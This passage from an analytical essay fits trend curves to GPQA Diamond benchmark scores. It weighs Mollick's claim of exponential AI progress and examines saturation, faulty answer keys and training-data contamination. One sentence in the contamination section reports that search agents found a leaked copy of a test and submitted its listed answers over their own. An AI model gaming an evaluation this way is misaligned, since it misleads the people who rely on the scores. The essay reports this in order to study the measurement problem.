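| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5% | 21.0 |

Vals AI's and Epoch AI's scores agree fairly well, which matters because changing testers partway through could distort the trend. Vals AI's scores are one or two points higher than Epoch AI's for GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and three or four points lower for o1 and the first Gemini 2.5 Pro. These differences mostly cancel, averaging about 0.3 points over the six models.

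No later model on Vals AI's list beat Gemini 3.1 Pro before the September update. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a slightly higher score, 96.3%, but Vals AI had not tested that model. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone determines when scores passed 95%. Without it, Vals AI's record would have reached 93.2% in April 2026, with GPT-5.5, and would not have passed 95% until July, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.2%.

The curves below are direct calculations from these scores. They are not fits that Epoch AI or Vals AI published.

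### Projecting the first two years to 2026

In its simplest form, each type of curve has two adjustable constants, so two scores are enough to fix it. GPT-4's 31% and Grok 4's 87% are 2.07 years apart. For an exponential, the growth rate is ln(87/31)/2.07, or 0.498 per year, which means that the score doubles about every 17 months. Grok 4 came out 1.147 years before 1 September 2026, so the exponential projects a score of

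87% × e^(0.498 × 1.147) = 154%.

For a logistic with a 100% ceiling, the calculation uses log-odds. These rose from −0.80 for GPT-4 to 1.90 for Grok 4, or by 1.303 a year. At that pace, they would reach 3.40, a score of 96.8%, on 1 September 2026.

The next table gives the results for all the curves, including a logistic that starts from 25%, the score expected from random guessing, instead of from zero. It shows projections for the day Gemini 3.1 Pro came out and for the day of Vals AI's last update.

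| Curve | Passes 100% | 19 February 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | October 2025 | 118% | 154% |
| Linear | December 2025 | 104% | 118% |
| Error decay | Never | 92.1% | 94.8% |
| Logistic | Never | 93.7% | 96.8% |
| Logistic with 25% floor | Never | 95.5% | 98.3% |
| Best measured score | – | 95.5% | 95.5% |

The exponential and the straight line give impossible scores. The other three curves come within 3.5 points of the measured score on both dates. In February, the logistic with a floor is closest, matching Gemini 3.1 Pro's score to a tenth of a point. By September, after half a year without a new record, error decay is closest.

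These differences are too small to show which of the three curves is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 189 of the 198 questions correctly, and the Wilson interval around that result runs from 91.6% to 97.6%. The September projections from error decay and the plain logistic fall inside that interval, while the floored logistic's 98.3% falls just outside it.

The exponential's failure in 2026 is also a weak test, because scores can't exceed 100% and an exponential curve eventually must. A fairer test is how well the curve matched earlier scores, when they were still well below that limit.

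### What a forecaster would have predicted in June 2024

In June 2024, the best score in Epoch AI's list was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 54%. A forecaster could have drawn curves through that score and GPT-4's, then extended them to 9 July 2025, when Grok 4 scored 87%. It would have been just as reasonable to start with Claude 2, which came out four weeks after GPT-4 and scored four percentage points higher. The table shows both sets of forecasts.

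| Curve | Starting from GPT-4 (31%) | Starting from Claude 2 (35%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 95.6% | 87.5% |
| Linear | 77.7% | 75.1% |
| Error decay | 69.7% | 68.7% |
| Logistic | 75.9% | 73.6% |
| Logistic with 25% floor | 87.2% | 81.4% |

With GPT-4 as the starting point, the floored logistic is almost exactly right and the exponential is nearly nine points too high. With Claude 2, the exponential is almost exactly right and the floored logistic is nearly six points too low. The other three curves are between 9 and 18 points too low in both cases, partly because reasoning models arrived that September.

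The choice of first model matters so much because the early scores are noisy. GPT-4's 31% has a standard error of about 3.3 points. If its score had been 28%, the exponential would have forecast 106% for July 2025 and the floored logistic 93%. With a score of 34%, the forecasts would have been 87% and 81%. The floored logistic is sensitive because 31% is only six points above random guessing, so a three-point error causes a 50% change in the estimated share of questions that GPT-4 could answer without guessing.

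In July 2025, a supporter of the exponential could have pointed to a successful forecast a year ahead. The forecast from Claude 2 missed Grok 4's score by half a point, well within the 2-point standard error Epoch AI gives for that score. But the same curve passes 100% in late October 2025 and reaches 116% by February 2026. An exponential described GPQA scores reasonably well for about two years, but stopped doing so within months of its best result.

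### Fitting every record score

A curve fitted to two points leaves out most of the data. A least-squares fit uses all the record scores and minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between them and the curve. The next table gives each curve's typical miss in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the average squared gap. The first column of results uses the 12 scores from Epoch AI, and the second adds the two later scores from Vals AI. Every curve has two adjustable constants, so none can fit better just by having more of them.

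| Curve | June 2023 to July 2025 | June 2023 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Linear | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Error decay | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Logistic | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Logistic with 25% floor | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Up to July 2025, the exponential fits as well as a straight line and slightly better than the plain logistic. The plain logistic fits less well because it assumes that scores start from zero, so it has to be fairly steep at 31%. The record instead rose slowly at first and then jumped in late 2024.

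However, the exponential fitted to 12 scores already fit poorly at the end of the record. It was about 7 points below o1's score in December 2024 and 5 points above Grok 4's seven months later, and it would have passed 100% around 10 September 2025. Adding two more scores raises its typical miss from 3.3 to 5.8 points, while the straight line's rises by only half a point.

The floored logistic fits best over both periods. It typically misses by just over two points, which is about what sampling error alone would produce, since the standard error of a single run is 1.5 to 3.5 points over this range of scores. A more complicated curve could follow the points more closely, but much of the improvement would come from fitting noise.

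Error decay fits the whole record worst, though it describes the last part well and had the closest projection for September 2026. On an error-decay curve, the fastest gains in points come at the beginning, but the actual gain was 23 points in the first year and 33 in the second.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reached a similar result with different data. It fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve (an asymmetric S-shape) and a straight line to eight record GPQA scores, but did not test an exponential. It ranked them by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as the fit improves and rises with each added constant, so lower is better. The AIC was 16.7 for the logistic, 16.8 for the Gompertz and 29.6 for the straight line.

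The logistic's lead over the straight line is less secure than it looks. The logistic has four adjustable constants, or one for every two scores, and ordinary AIC penalises extra constants too lightly when there are so few data points. The standard correction for small samples cuts its lead from 12.9 to about 2. If the size of the noise counts as another constant, as it usually does, the corrected AIC favours the straight line. The method's estimated ceilings are also doubtful. It gave 92% for GPQA, which proved too low, and 104% for HumanEval, which is impossible.

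Foà, Premoli and Bertolotti describe GPQA progress as "logarithmic" in *The Declining Cost of Intelligence*. They collected the scores of 209 models from LLM Stats, a website that gathers developers' announcements, and plotted a rolling average and a running record up to April 2026. Both show gains shrinking as scores approach the maximum. A mathematical logarithmic curve rises fastest at the start and slows from then on, but in Epoch AI's runs, scores rose more in the second year than in the first. A logarithmic curve also has no upper limit, while GPQA scores cannot exceed 100%.

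The LLM Stats data also contain a doubtful score for GPT-4o. Foà and colleagues drew the record both with and without GPT-4o because, in their data, it outperformed every other model for more than nine months after its release in May 2024. Epoch AI measured GPT-4o at 49%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed it after 38 days. The LLM Stats score probably comes from a different version of GPT-4o or a different test setting. Foà and colleagues' finding that progress slowed near the top rests on scores from late 2025 and 2026, so it doesn't depend on GPT-4o.

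*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that benchmark scores generally follow a roughly S-shaped path, both over time and when plotted against computing power. On GPQA the S starts from the chance floor, so the logistic with a floor suits it better.

### Which quantity doubled on schedule

The fits can also be expressed as doubling times, which should stay the same from one period to the next if growth is exponential. The table shows the doubling times in months for four candidates over three periods. The first two periods use Epoch AI's scores, and the third uses Vals AI's scores for both Grok 4 (88.1%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (95.5%), so no period mixes scores from the two testers.

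| Period | Score doubles | Errors halve | Odds double | Guess-corrected odds double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 to June 2024 | 15 | 21 | 8.8 | 4.3 |
| June 2024 to July 2025 | 18 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| July 2025 to February 2026 | 64 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 4.8 |

The last column is corrected for the expected benefit of guessing. For a score *s*, the corrected odds are (*s* − 0.25)/(1 − *s*), or 0.09 for GPT-4 and 0.63 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

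The score clearly fails the test. Its doubling time lengthens from 15 months to 64, because a score of 88% has little room to grow. The error rate's halving time shortens, from 21 months at the first period's rate to about 5 at the last one's. The doubling time of the ordinary odds varies less, and that of the guess-corrected odds varies least, staying between 4.3 and 4.8 months.

The odds of a correct answer on GPQA grew roughly exponentially until early 2026. Vals AI's results support this even without Epoch AI's. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Grok 4 in July 2025, the ordinary odds in Vals AI's tests doubled every 4.8 months, almost the same pace as in the following seven months.

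The regularity in the last column is partly luck. Shifting GPT-4's score by up to one standard error in either direction would put the column's first entry anywhere from 3.1 to 5.5 months. The third row depends on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Leaving that model out and extending the period to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 makes the ordinary odds double every 8.5 months instead of every 4.9.

Vals AI's record also did not rise further between February and September 2026. At the earlier pace, the odds would have risen from 21 to about 51, or a score of 98%. Wrong answer keys could have caused the stall by putting the real ceiling below 100%. A slowdown in the models or a lucky score in February could also explain it.

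Over the whole record, the odds of a correct answer doubled about every six to eight months and the error rate halved about every eight to ten, though the pace varied a good deal. The odds grew 47-fold, from 0.45 to 21, doubling every 5.8 months up to February 2026, or every 7.0 months if the flat period up to September is included. If the record starts from the 39% that GPT-4 scored when GPQA came out, instead of Epoch AI's 31%, the doubling times are 6.4 and 7.7 months. The error rate fell from 69% to 4.5%, halving every 8.2 months up to February, or every 9.8 months up to September.

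### Mollick's argument

Mollick's March 2026 essay is the best-known use of the GPQA record as evidence of exponential progress. The following steps are a reconstruction of his reasoning.

Premise 1: GPQA scores have risen along an exponential curve.

Premise 2: Other measures of AI ability have the same shape.

Premise 3: The shape of these curves is the shape of the improvement in AI's abilities.

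Conclusion: AI's abilities are improving exponentially.

Mollick supports the first premise with a chart of GPQA scores that has a dashed exponential line and shows the best models reaching 94%. He supports the second mainly with METR's graph of time horizons. He adds that readers who distrust that graph will find that "most graphs of AI ability have that same curve", and the GPQA chart is one of his four examples, all scored as percentages. He never states the third premise, but he can't get from test scores to abilities in general without it.

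Mollick says the exponential improvement explains why people began handing whole tasks to AI agents in late 2025, instead of working through each step with a chatbot. He thinks nobody can understand where AI is heading without taking this improvement into account.

*Large language models are not improving exponentially* mainly disputes the first two premises. Its most basic objection is that GPQA scores cannot exceed 100%. It argues that if the percentages mean something, so does the limit, and nobody should fit a curve that goes through it. If they mean nothing, the chart is not evidence for exponential progress or anything else.

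The dilemma is an argument against an exponential in the score itself, but someone who accepts both the scores and the cap can still look for exponential growth in the odds of a correct answer. The exponential in Mollick's chart runs through the raw percentages instead.

The reply's second objection is to the curve's fit. The eight newest models on Mollick's chart, which include every release since autumn 2025, all lie below his dashed line. Points should scatter on both sides of a well-fitted curve. If each model were equally likely to land above or below the line, the chance of all eight landing below it would be 1 in 256.

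This evidence is weaker than it looks from the number, because it overlaps with the first objection. Mollick's line is flat at 100% from the end of 2025, so no model released in 2026 could score above it. Only the models from the autumn, such as GPT-5.1 in November, add new evidence. The record scores still support the reply on this point, because the exponential through GPT-4 and Grok 4 had already passed 100% when Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.7% in November 2025.

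The reply suggests, judging by eye, that a straight line from about 30% to 93% would fit the main models much better than the exponential, and that a logistic would fit better still. Least-squares fits for the period up to February 2026 support this. The straight line's typical error is 3.9 points, compared with 5.8 for the exponential. The plain logistic is only slightly better than the line, at 3.7, but adding the 25% floor clearly improves it. In July 2025 the straight line and the exponential fitted equally well, so the reply's conclusion would have been premature then.

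Mollick qualifies his claim in two places. The essay makes an exception for models that have reached the top possible score. That would cover a flat line at 100%, but growth in the record score slowed well before that. The record rose by 2.6 points a month between June 2024 and July 2025, and by about 1.0 point a month over the next seven months, when the best scores were between 88% and 95%. On an exponential curve, the monthly gain would have kept increasing.

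The more important qualification is in the post on X, quoted in the reply, which says the improvement is "technically" logistic. With that change, the first premise is close to what the GPQA record shows. But the conclusion then covers only the odds of answering these particular questions correctly. Extending it to AI's abilities in general still depends on the third premise, which GPQA scores alone can't establish.

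Mollick's warning about sudden changes holds even if the curve isn't exponential, since a fast rise is enough to cause them. The best GPQA score went from 54% to 87% in just over a year, passing the experts' 70%. Anyone who had planned around the June 2024 models would have been badly out of date by the following summer.

In a later essay, *The Twilight of the Chatbots*, Mollick gives a simple test for exponential growth, that each change be larger than the one before over equal lengths of time. GPQA scores passed this test once and then failed it. They rose by 23 points in the year to June 2024 and by 33 in the next 13 months, but by only 7 in the nearly 14 months after that, using Vals AI's scores for the last period. The odds of a correct answer passed both times, rising by 0.7, 5.5 and 13.6 over the same periods. The essay doesn't use GPQA. Its evidence comes mostly from tests of how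 much human work AI can do, and Mollick writes that results on these are growing even faster than exponentially.

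## What saturation does to a fitted curve

The record GPQA score reported by Vals AI did not rise between February and September 2026. The models may have stopped getting better at science, or they may have kept improving but the test had become too easy to show it, which is called saturation.

### Defining saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are near the highest achievable score and so close together that noise could explain the differences. If the scores are that close together but well below that maximum, the benchmark has only stagnated. For example, every current model might share a weakness, and a new training method could spread the scores out again.

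Saturation is different from reaching human level. The GPQA record passed the experts' 70% in late 2024, when o1 scored 77%. For more than a year after that score, the test kept separating strong models from weaker ones, and the record rose by almost 20 more points. Saturation also differs from a real slowdown in ability, which should appear on harder tests too.

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index based on a benchmark's five best scores:

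*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE, and index = e^(−*R*²).

Here *s*₁ is the best score, *s*₅ is the fifth best, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. If the difference is much smaller than SE, *R* is near 0 and the index is near 1. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high. The standard error comes from the usual sampling-error formula, but replaces the number of questions with its square root, so GPQA Diamond's 198 questions count as about 14. Without this adjustment, benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions would dominate the comparison and almost never look saturated.

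The study covers 60 text benchmarks, most of them taken from large developers' model reports. Saturation was high or very high in 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. In a joint analysis of all the benchmarks' properties, age and number of questions had the most consistent effects. The effect of size comes partly from how the index is calculated, because more questions mean a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. GPQA Diamond was written by experts, but it is also small, which is associated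 with higher saturation.

For GPQA Diamond, Akhtar and colleagues list five scores by 2025 models, from 82.9% to 87.7%. Their formula gives these scores a saturation index of 0.88, which counts as high, but the record rose to 95.5% in February 2026. The index was high too early because it uses the best score so far as its estimate of the ceiling, so any group of closely matched leaders counts as near the ceiling. LiveBench, a test with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 although its leading models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and they accept that stagnation and saturation are often hard to tell apart. A high index is therefore not a reason to make a fitted curve level off.

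### GPQA's retirement

By September 2026 the evidence for saturation was much stronger. The five best scores on Vals AI's list ran from 93.9% to 95.5%, a difference of three questions, and the index had risen to 0.97. Calculating the index with all 198 questions instead of 14 gives lower values, 0.16 for the 2025 scores and 0.64 for the 2026 ones, but the rise is just as clear. Of the 138 entries on Vals AI's final list, 26 scored above 90%, and Vals AI said it had stopped testing new models because the benchmark was saturated. Epoch AI had already called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May, in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), though it described the benchmark's staying power as remarkable.

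Harder physics tests help show whether the models themselves had stalled. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check the questions and answer keys of six benchmarks, which did not include GPQA, and then retested several models. The table compares two models with nearly equal GPQA scores, one from the start of the flat period and one from near its end. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from experts. CMT-Benchmark covers condensed matter theory, and CritPt contains research-level problems.

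| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 95.5% | 95.2% |
| HLE-Physics, corrected | 64.9% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark, corrected | 78.1% | 87.2% |
| CritPt, corrected | 54.6% | 87.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol also led Gemini 3.1 Pro on all three physics tests before the corrections, by between 6 and 15 points. The CritPt gap is probably overstated, because GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro at a lower setting, whereas both ran at high effort on the other two tests. Two models from different companies are too few to establish a trend, and physics is only one of GPQA's three subjects. Still, the best available models were getting better at physics during the months when the GPQA record was flat, so at least part of the plateau came from the test.

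### Faulty questions

Scores can also level off well below 100% if some questions or answer keys are wrong. Ansari and colleagues found many such faults. After the physicists repaired 29 of the 50 questions on CMT-Benchmark and dropped one, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. On PHYBench, another of the six, a grading program marked P/(3√6) wrong because the answer key wrote the same quantity as √6P/18. GPQA avoids this last problem because its questions are multiple choice and are answered with a letter.

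The improvement on HLE-Physics, from 47.3% to 78.7%, is less convincing. The physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so any faulty questions it had passed at least once stayed in. The corrected version keeps 116 of the original 202 questions. The model got the equivalent of about 96 correct answers before the review and 91 after it, so the higher percentage comes from a shorter test.

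Even a few faulty questions matter once scores are high, because they make up a growing share of what models still get wrong. *MMGist* (2026), a study of benchmarks that use images, ran 12 models on 23,250 questions. All 12 got the same 695 wrong, and a manual check found defects in 27.8% of those, or about 193 questions, which is less than 1% of the whole collection.

The most careful published estimate for GPQA Diamond comes from *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026). They collected 114 models' answers to questions from seven benchmarks and fitted two curves to each question. In one, the chance of matching the answer key rises to 100% as models get stronger, and in the other it falls to zero. If the falling curve fits better, the strongest models tend to choose a different answer from the key, which suggests that the key is wrong.

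This method flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions that Land and Bikel fitted, or 3.6%. Across all seven benchmarks, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong keys, according to labels from a strong AI model. But that check doesn't confirm the six GPQA flags, because Land and Bikel assumed that every GPQA key was correct instead of judging expert questions without experts. A sound question that misleads even the best models would produce the same pattern. If all six keys are wrong and the rest are right, a perfect model would score 192 out of 198, or 97.0%.

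*Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), a self-published audit by an independent researcher, reports a far higher defect rate of at least 26%. Its numbers are hard to rely on, since its summary puts the minimum error rate for Humanity's Last Exam at 47% in one place and 58% in another. The 26% figure is also hard to reconcile with the scores. It would mean about 51 faulty questions in Diamond, yet GPT-6 Astra missed only about seven questions, so it must have given the expected answer to at least 44 of the faulty ones. That could happen if most of the defects were harmless slips or if the model had seen the answers, but the audit may also have counted too many defects.

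A strong model can still get a flawed question right. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a benchmark on UK public health advice, manually reviewed 800 questions and found about 5.5% ambiguous or invalid. Most of these had two equally good answers. A model that guesses between them matches the key half the time, so the expected ceiling is about 97% rather than 94.5%. The share of faulty questions in GPQA could likewise be larger than the gap between its ceiling and 100%.

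### How the assumed ceiling decides the verdict

GPQA's ceiling is plausibly between about 97% and 100%. Three scores show how much the ceiling matters: GPT-4's 31% in June 2023, Grok 4's 87% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% about 1.2 years later. The first two scores are from Epoch AI and the third is from Artificial Analysis.

If a score *s* follows a logistic curve with ceiling *c*, the logarithm of *s*/(*c* − *s*) rises linearly over time. With a 100% ceiling, it is ln(87/13) = 1.90 for Grok 4 and ln(96.3/3.7) = 3.26 for GPT-6 Astra. That is a rise of 1.36 in 1.2 years, or 1.13 per year, compared with 1.30 per year over the two years before Grok 4, so progress seems to have slowed.

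With a 97% ceiling, the two values are ln(87/10) = 2.16 and ln(96.3/0.7) = 4.92. The slope is now 2.30 per year, up from 1.41, so the same scores seem to show progress speeding up. The next table gives the results for four ceilings, assuming that a model can never get credit for a question whose answer key is wrong.

| Ceiling | Wrong keys | Slope to July 2025 | Slope after July 2025 | Apparent trend |
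|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.30 | 1.13 | Slowing |
| 99% | 2 | 1.34 | 1.33 | Steady |
| 98% | 4 | 1.37 | 1.64 | Speeding up |
| 97% | 6 | 1.41 | 2.30 | Speeding up sharply |

Two wrong answer keys lower the ceiling enough to change the fitted curve from a slowdown to steady growth. The effect is this large because a lower ceiling shrinks the last model's remaining gap by a much larger proportion than the others'. Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 97% cuts Grok 4's gap by less than a quarter, from 13 points to 10, but cuts GPT-6 Astra's by four-fifths, from 3.7 points to 0.7.

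Sampling error makes the verdict even less certain. GPT-6 Astra's score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. With a 100% ceiling, a score one standard error lower would give a slope of 0.87, a marked slowdown, and a score one standard error higher would give 1.50, an acceleration. With a 97% ceiling, the lower score would give 1.4, the same as before July 2025, and the higher score would exceed the ceiling, leaving the logarithm undefined. The models share part of this error, but with a 97% ceiling, one more or one fewer correct answer would change the slope to 3.4 or 1.8, respectively.

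Correcting for guessing with (*s* − 0.25)/(*c* − *s*) also makes growth before July 2025 look faster, because GPT-4 scored close to the 25% chance floor. The ceiling at which growth looks steady then falls from 99% to about 97.3%. An analyst who assumes a 98% ceiling would therefore find a slowdown in the same three scores with the correction and an acceleration without it.

### Dropping points, fitting the ceiling or changing the test

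The simplest remedy is to leave out scores near the ceiling. Below 90%, a wrong assumption about the ceiling does little harm. Lowering the assumed ceiling from 100% to 97% moves Grok 4's value on the logarithmic scale by only 0.26, compared with 1.66 for GPT-6 Astra. But a 90% cut-off removes the two newest models from the 14-model record, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose scores count most clearly against an exponential. It also biases the fit, because a model whose true accuracy is close to 90% stays in the data only if its measured score happens to fall below the cut-off, which pulls the end of the curve down. Cutting the data at a date chosen in advance reduces this bias but still discards the latest scores.

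Another option is to let the fitting program estimate the ceiling along with the other constants. With only three scores, this can't test anything, because a logistic with an adjustable ceiling passes exactly through all three points of the example. Its ceiling is about 99%, and growth looks steady because the formula requires it. More scores help only if several lie on the plateau. Even then, the estimated ceiling may reflect a real slowdown in the models rather than a limit of the test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* estimated a ceiling of 92% for GPQA, which shows how badly such a fit can go wrong.

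Land and Bikel had similar trouble when they estimated a separate ceiling for each of 19,164 questions. Nearly two-thirds of the estimates ended up at almost exactly 100% and another 151 at almost exactly zero, which made it hard to rank the questions within either group. Some fits also settled on a poor solution when a better one existed. They got more reliable results by fixing the ceiling at 100%, then at zero, and comparing the fits. The same approach suits GPQA, where an analyst can repeat the fit with ceilings of 97%, 98%, 99% and 100% and publish all the results. The drawback is that this gives a range of answers instead of a single growth rate, and the range includes both slowing and accelerating growth.

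The remaining option is a harder test. Epoch AI argues that the classic recipe behind GPQA no longer works. That recipe uses plain-text questions with easily graded answers, on tasks that human experts can do in a few hours and still beat the models. A new benchmark has to drop at least one of these features. It could use images, set much longer tasks, rely on human judges, or ask for things no human has done, such as solving open problems in mathematics. All of these benchmarks take more time and money to build.

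A new test can also be flawed. SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, had serious design problems, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a related and widely used test, are also broken. If no model can pass a broken task, scores on SWE-Bench Pro will level off near 70%, and anyone who fits a curve with a 100% ceiling will see a slowdown that has nothing to do with the models. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regularly replacing old questions with new ones, which may keep a benchmark useful for longer but also changes what a given score means. A trend fitted across versions therefore combines results from partly different tests.

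Switching tests also makes it hard to compare scores from before and after the switch. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.2% on GPQA Diamond and 47.3% on the uncorrected HLE-Physics, so a chart that moved from one test to the other would show the score halving with no change in the model. Linking the two requires models that have taken both tests and scored well away from the floor and the ceiling on each. Early models such as GPT-4 may score too low on HLE-Physics to be useful for this, and the newest models score too high on GPQA. Vals AI has decided to stop testing new models on GPQA, so its list will gain no more models with scores on both tests. Epoch AI uses models that have taken several tests to place results from 59 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, on a single scale.

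## What contamination does to a fitted curve

Contamination, a model's exposure to benchmark questions or answers, can raise scores anywhere on the curve, whereas wrong answer keys hold down the scores of strong models. GPQA's questions have been public since November 2023, so developers of later models have had more chances to include them in training data, even by accident. A curve fitted to GPQA scores over time may therefore partly reflect the spread of the questions across the web.

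### How test material reaches a model

Language models learn from huge collections of text, which can include test questions. A model trained on a question and its answer may recall the answer instead of working it out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchleaking".

Developers usually filter out text that matches a test question word for word, but a reworded question gets through. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such near-copies in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least one near-copy for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems they checked from the programming contest site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the near-copies.

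Training on near-copies of some benchmark questions can also raise scores on the others. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on near-copies of part of MuSR, a reasoning test, at the rate they had estimated for real training data, about 4 items in 10,000. Scores on the held-back MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points. The effect varied between the benchmarks they tested, which did not include GPQA.

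A model with web search can find the answers during the test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reports that some search agents found a copy of the test online, noted that the listed answer differed from their own, and submitted the listed one. Testing without web access prevents this.

Developers can also raise a score without any leak, by training a model on new questions in the benchmark's style or on its answer format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared two models' scores on 89 programming tasks with their scores on altered versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Tuning towards the original tasks could explain these drops, but some of the altered tasks may be harder.

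### Why later models are more exposed

GPT-4 and Claude 2, the first two models in the GPQA record, came out before GPQA, so they can't have trained on the published set. Every later model could have, and the opportunities have grown as people have uploaded copies of GPQA to Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, and as training collections have become thousands of times larger since 2020.

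Some benchmark authors already treat a model's release date as a sign of possible contamination. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper on Humanity's Last Exam, separately lists models released after its questions became public, because their developers had access to the questions.

Exposure can change quickly from one model to the next. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* checked whether two Kimi models mentioned grading rules that appeared only in the hidden part of a programming benchmark. An automatic judge found likely cases on 1 of 63 tasks for Kimi-K3 and 9 of 63 for its successor, Kimi-K3.1-Pro.

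A fixed test can get easier even if nobody leaks it, because newer models know more. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of web research, without search tools. On new questions about facts from the previous 90 days, every model scored below 2% without search. People needed about the same effort for both sets of questions, so the new ones were probably not much harder. Being able to answer from memory is a flaw in a search test, because the score is supposed to measure searching. But GPQA is meant to measure scientific knowledge as well as reasoning, so a higher score that comes from learning more science is valid.

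Contamination and real ability both tend to rise with release date, so a curve fitted to scores against dates shows their combined effect. No choice of curve can separate the two.

### The arithmetic of a leak

Suppose that a share *f* of the questions has leaked and the model always answers those correctly. If it would score *s* without the leak, and the leaked questions are as hard as the rest, its measured score is

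*m* = *f* + (1 − *f*)*s*.

If a fraction *f* of the questions leaked and the model answers all of those correctly, a score of *s* rises by *f*(1 − *s*). This increase shrinks as the model improves, because a better model would have answered more of the leaked questions correctly anyway. With *f* = 10%, a score of 50% becomes 55%, but a score of 90% becomes only 91%.

The next table shows a hypothetical series of models whose true score rises by 12 points every year. The questions start to leak in year 2, and the leaked share grows by 10 percentage points a year.

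| Year | True score | Leaked share | Measured score | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% | 30.0% | – |
| 1 | 42% | 0% | 42.0% | 12.0 |
| 2 | 54% | 10% | 58.6% | 16.6 |
| 3 | 66% | 20% | 72.8% | 14.2 |
| 4 | 78% | 30% | 84.6% | 11.8 |
| 5 | 90% | 40% | 94.0% | 9.4 |

The measured scores form an S-shape although the true scores lie on a straight line. An analyst who saw only the first three measured scores would wrongly conclude that the models' progress was speeding up, or that it was slowing down if they saw only the last four.

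The share of wrong answers changes in a simpler way, from 1 − *s* to (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*). A 10% leak therefore removes a tenth of the errors at any score. If the leak were the same for every model, the error rate would take just as long to halve. Errors seem to fall faster than they do only if the leak grows from earlier models to later ones.

Solving the formula for the leaked share gives *f* = (*m* − *s*)/(1 − *s*). If no questions had leaked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 72% would have to have leaked to Grok 4 for leakage alone to explain the rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 54% to Grok 4's 87% on GPQA.

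A smaller leak could still shift dates and growth rates. If 30% of the questions had leaked to o1, its 77% would correspond to a true score of 67%, below the experts' 70%. The same leak would lower Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.5% only to 93.6%. If 30% of the questions had leaked to Gemini 3.1 Pro and none to GPT-4, the odds of a correct answer would have doubled every 6.4 months on average instead of every 5.8.

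GPT-5.6-luna scores 26 points higher with extra reasoning. Its training data are the same at every reasoning setting, so answers memorised from a leak are unlikely to account for much of that gain.

### Leaked GPQA questions

The most direct evidence of a GPQA leak comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which tested four base models, which are trained to continue text but not further trained as assistants. Each model received five solved examples and a test question, answered it, and kept writing. A program compared the extra text with the rest of the test set. It counted a question as leaked only if the model had reproduced the full question, all the options and the correct answer exactly, apart from differences in capitals and spacing.

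Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 155 of the 448 questions (34.6%) in GPQA's main set this way. The other three models reproduced none completely. They may still be contaminated, because the method misses reworded copies and anything a model has memorised but doesn't write out.

ERNIE's normal score on the set was 59.2%, which falls to 32.8% if every leaked question counts as wrong. The lower score is too harsh, since the model could probably have solved some of those questions unaided. The two scores imply that it correctly answered 118 of the 155 leaked questions (76%) and 147 of the other 293 (50%). The three models without detected leaks scored between 47.5% and 50.9% on the whole set. If the leaked questions were about as hard as the others, the leak added roughly nine points to ERNIE's score.

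With perfect recall, ERNIE would have scored 67% under the leak formula, eight points above its actual score. Seeing a question in training evidently doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so the formula's estimate is close to the largest effect a leak of a given size can have.

The GPQA record consists of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and does not include ERNIE. Outsiders can't run the same test on those models because their base versions are not public. The ERNIE result shows that a large GPQA leak can happen, but not that one affected the models that set the trend.

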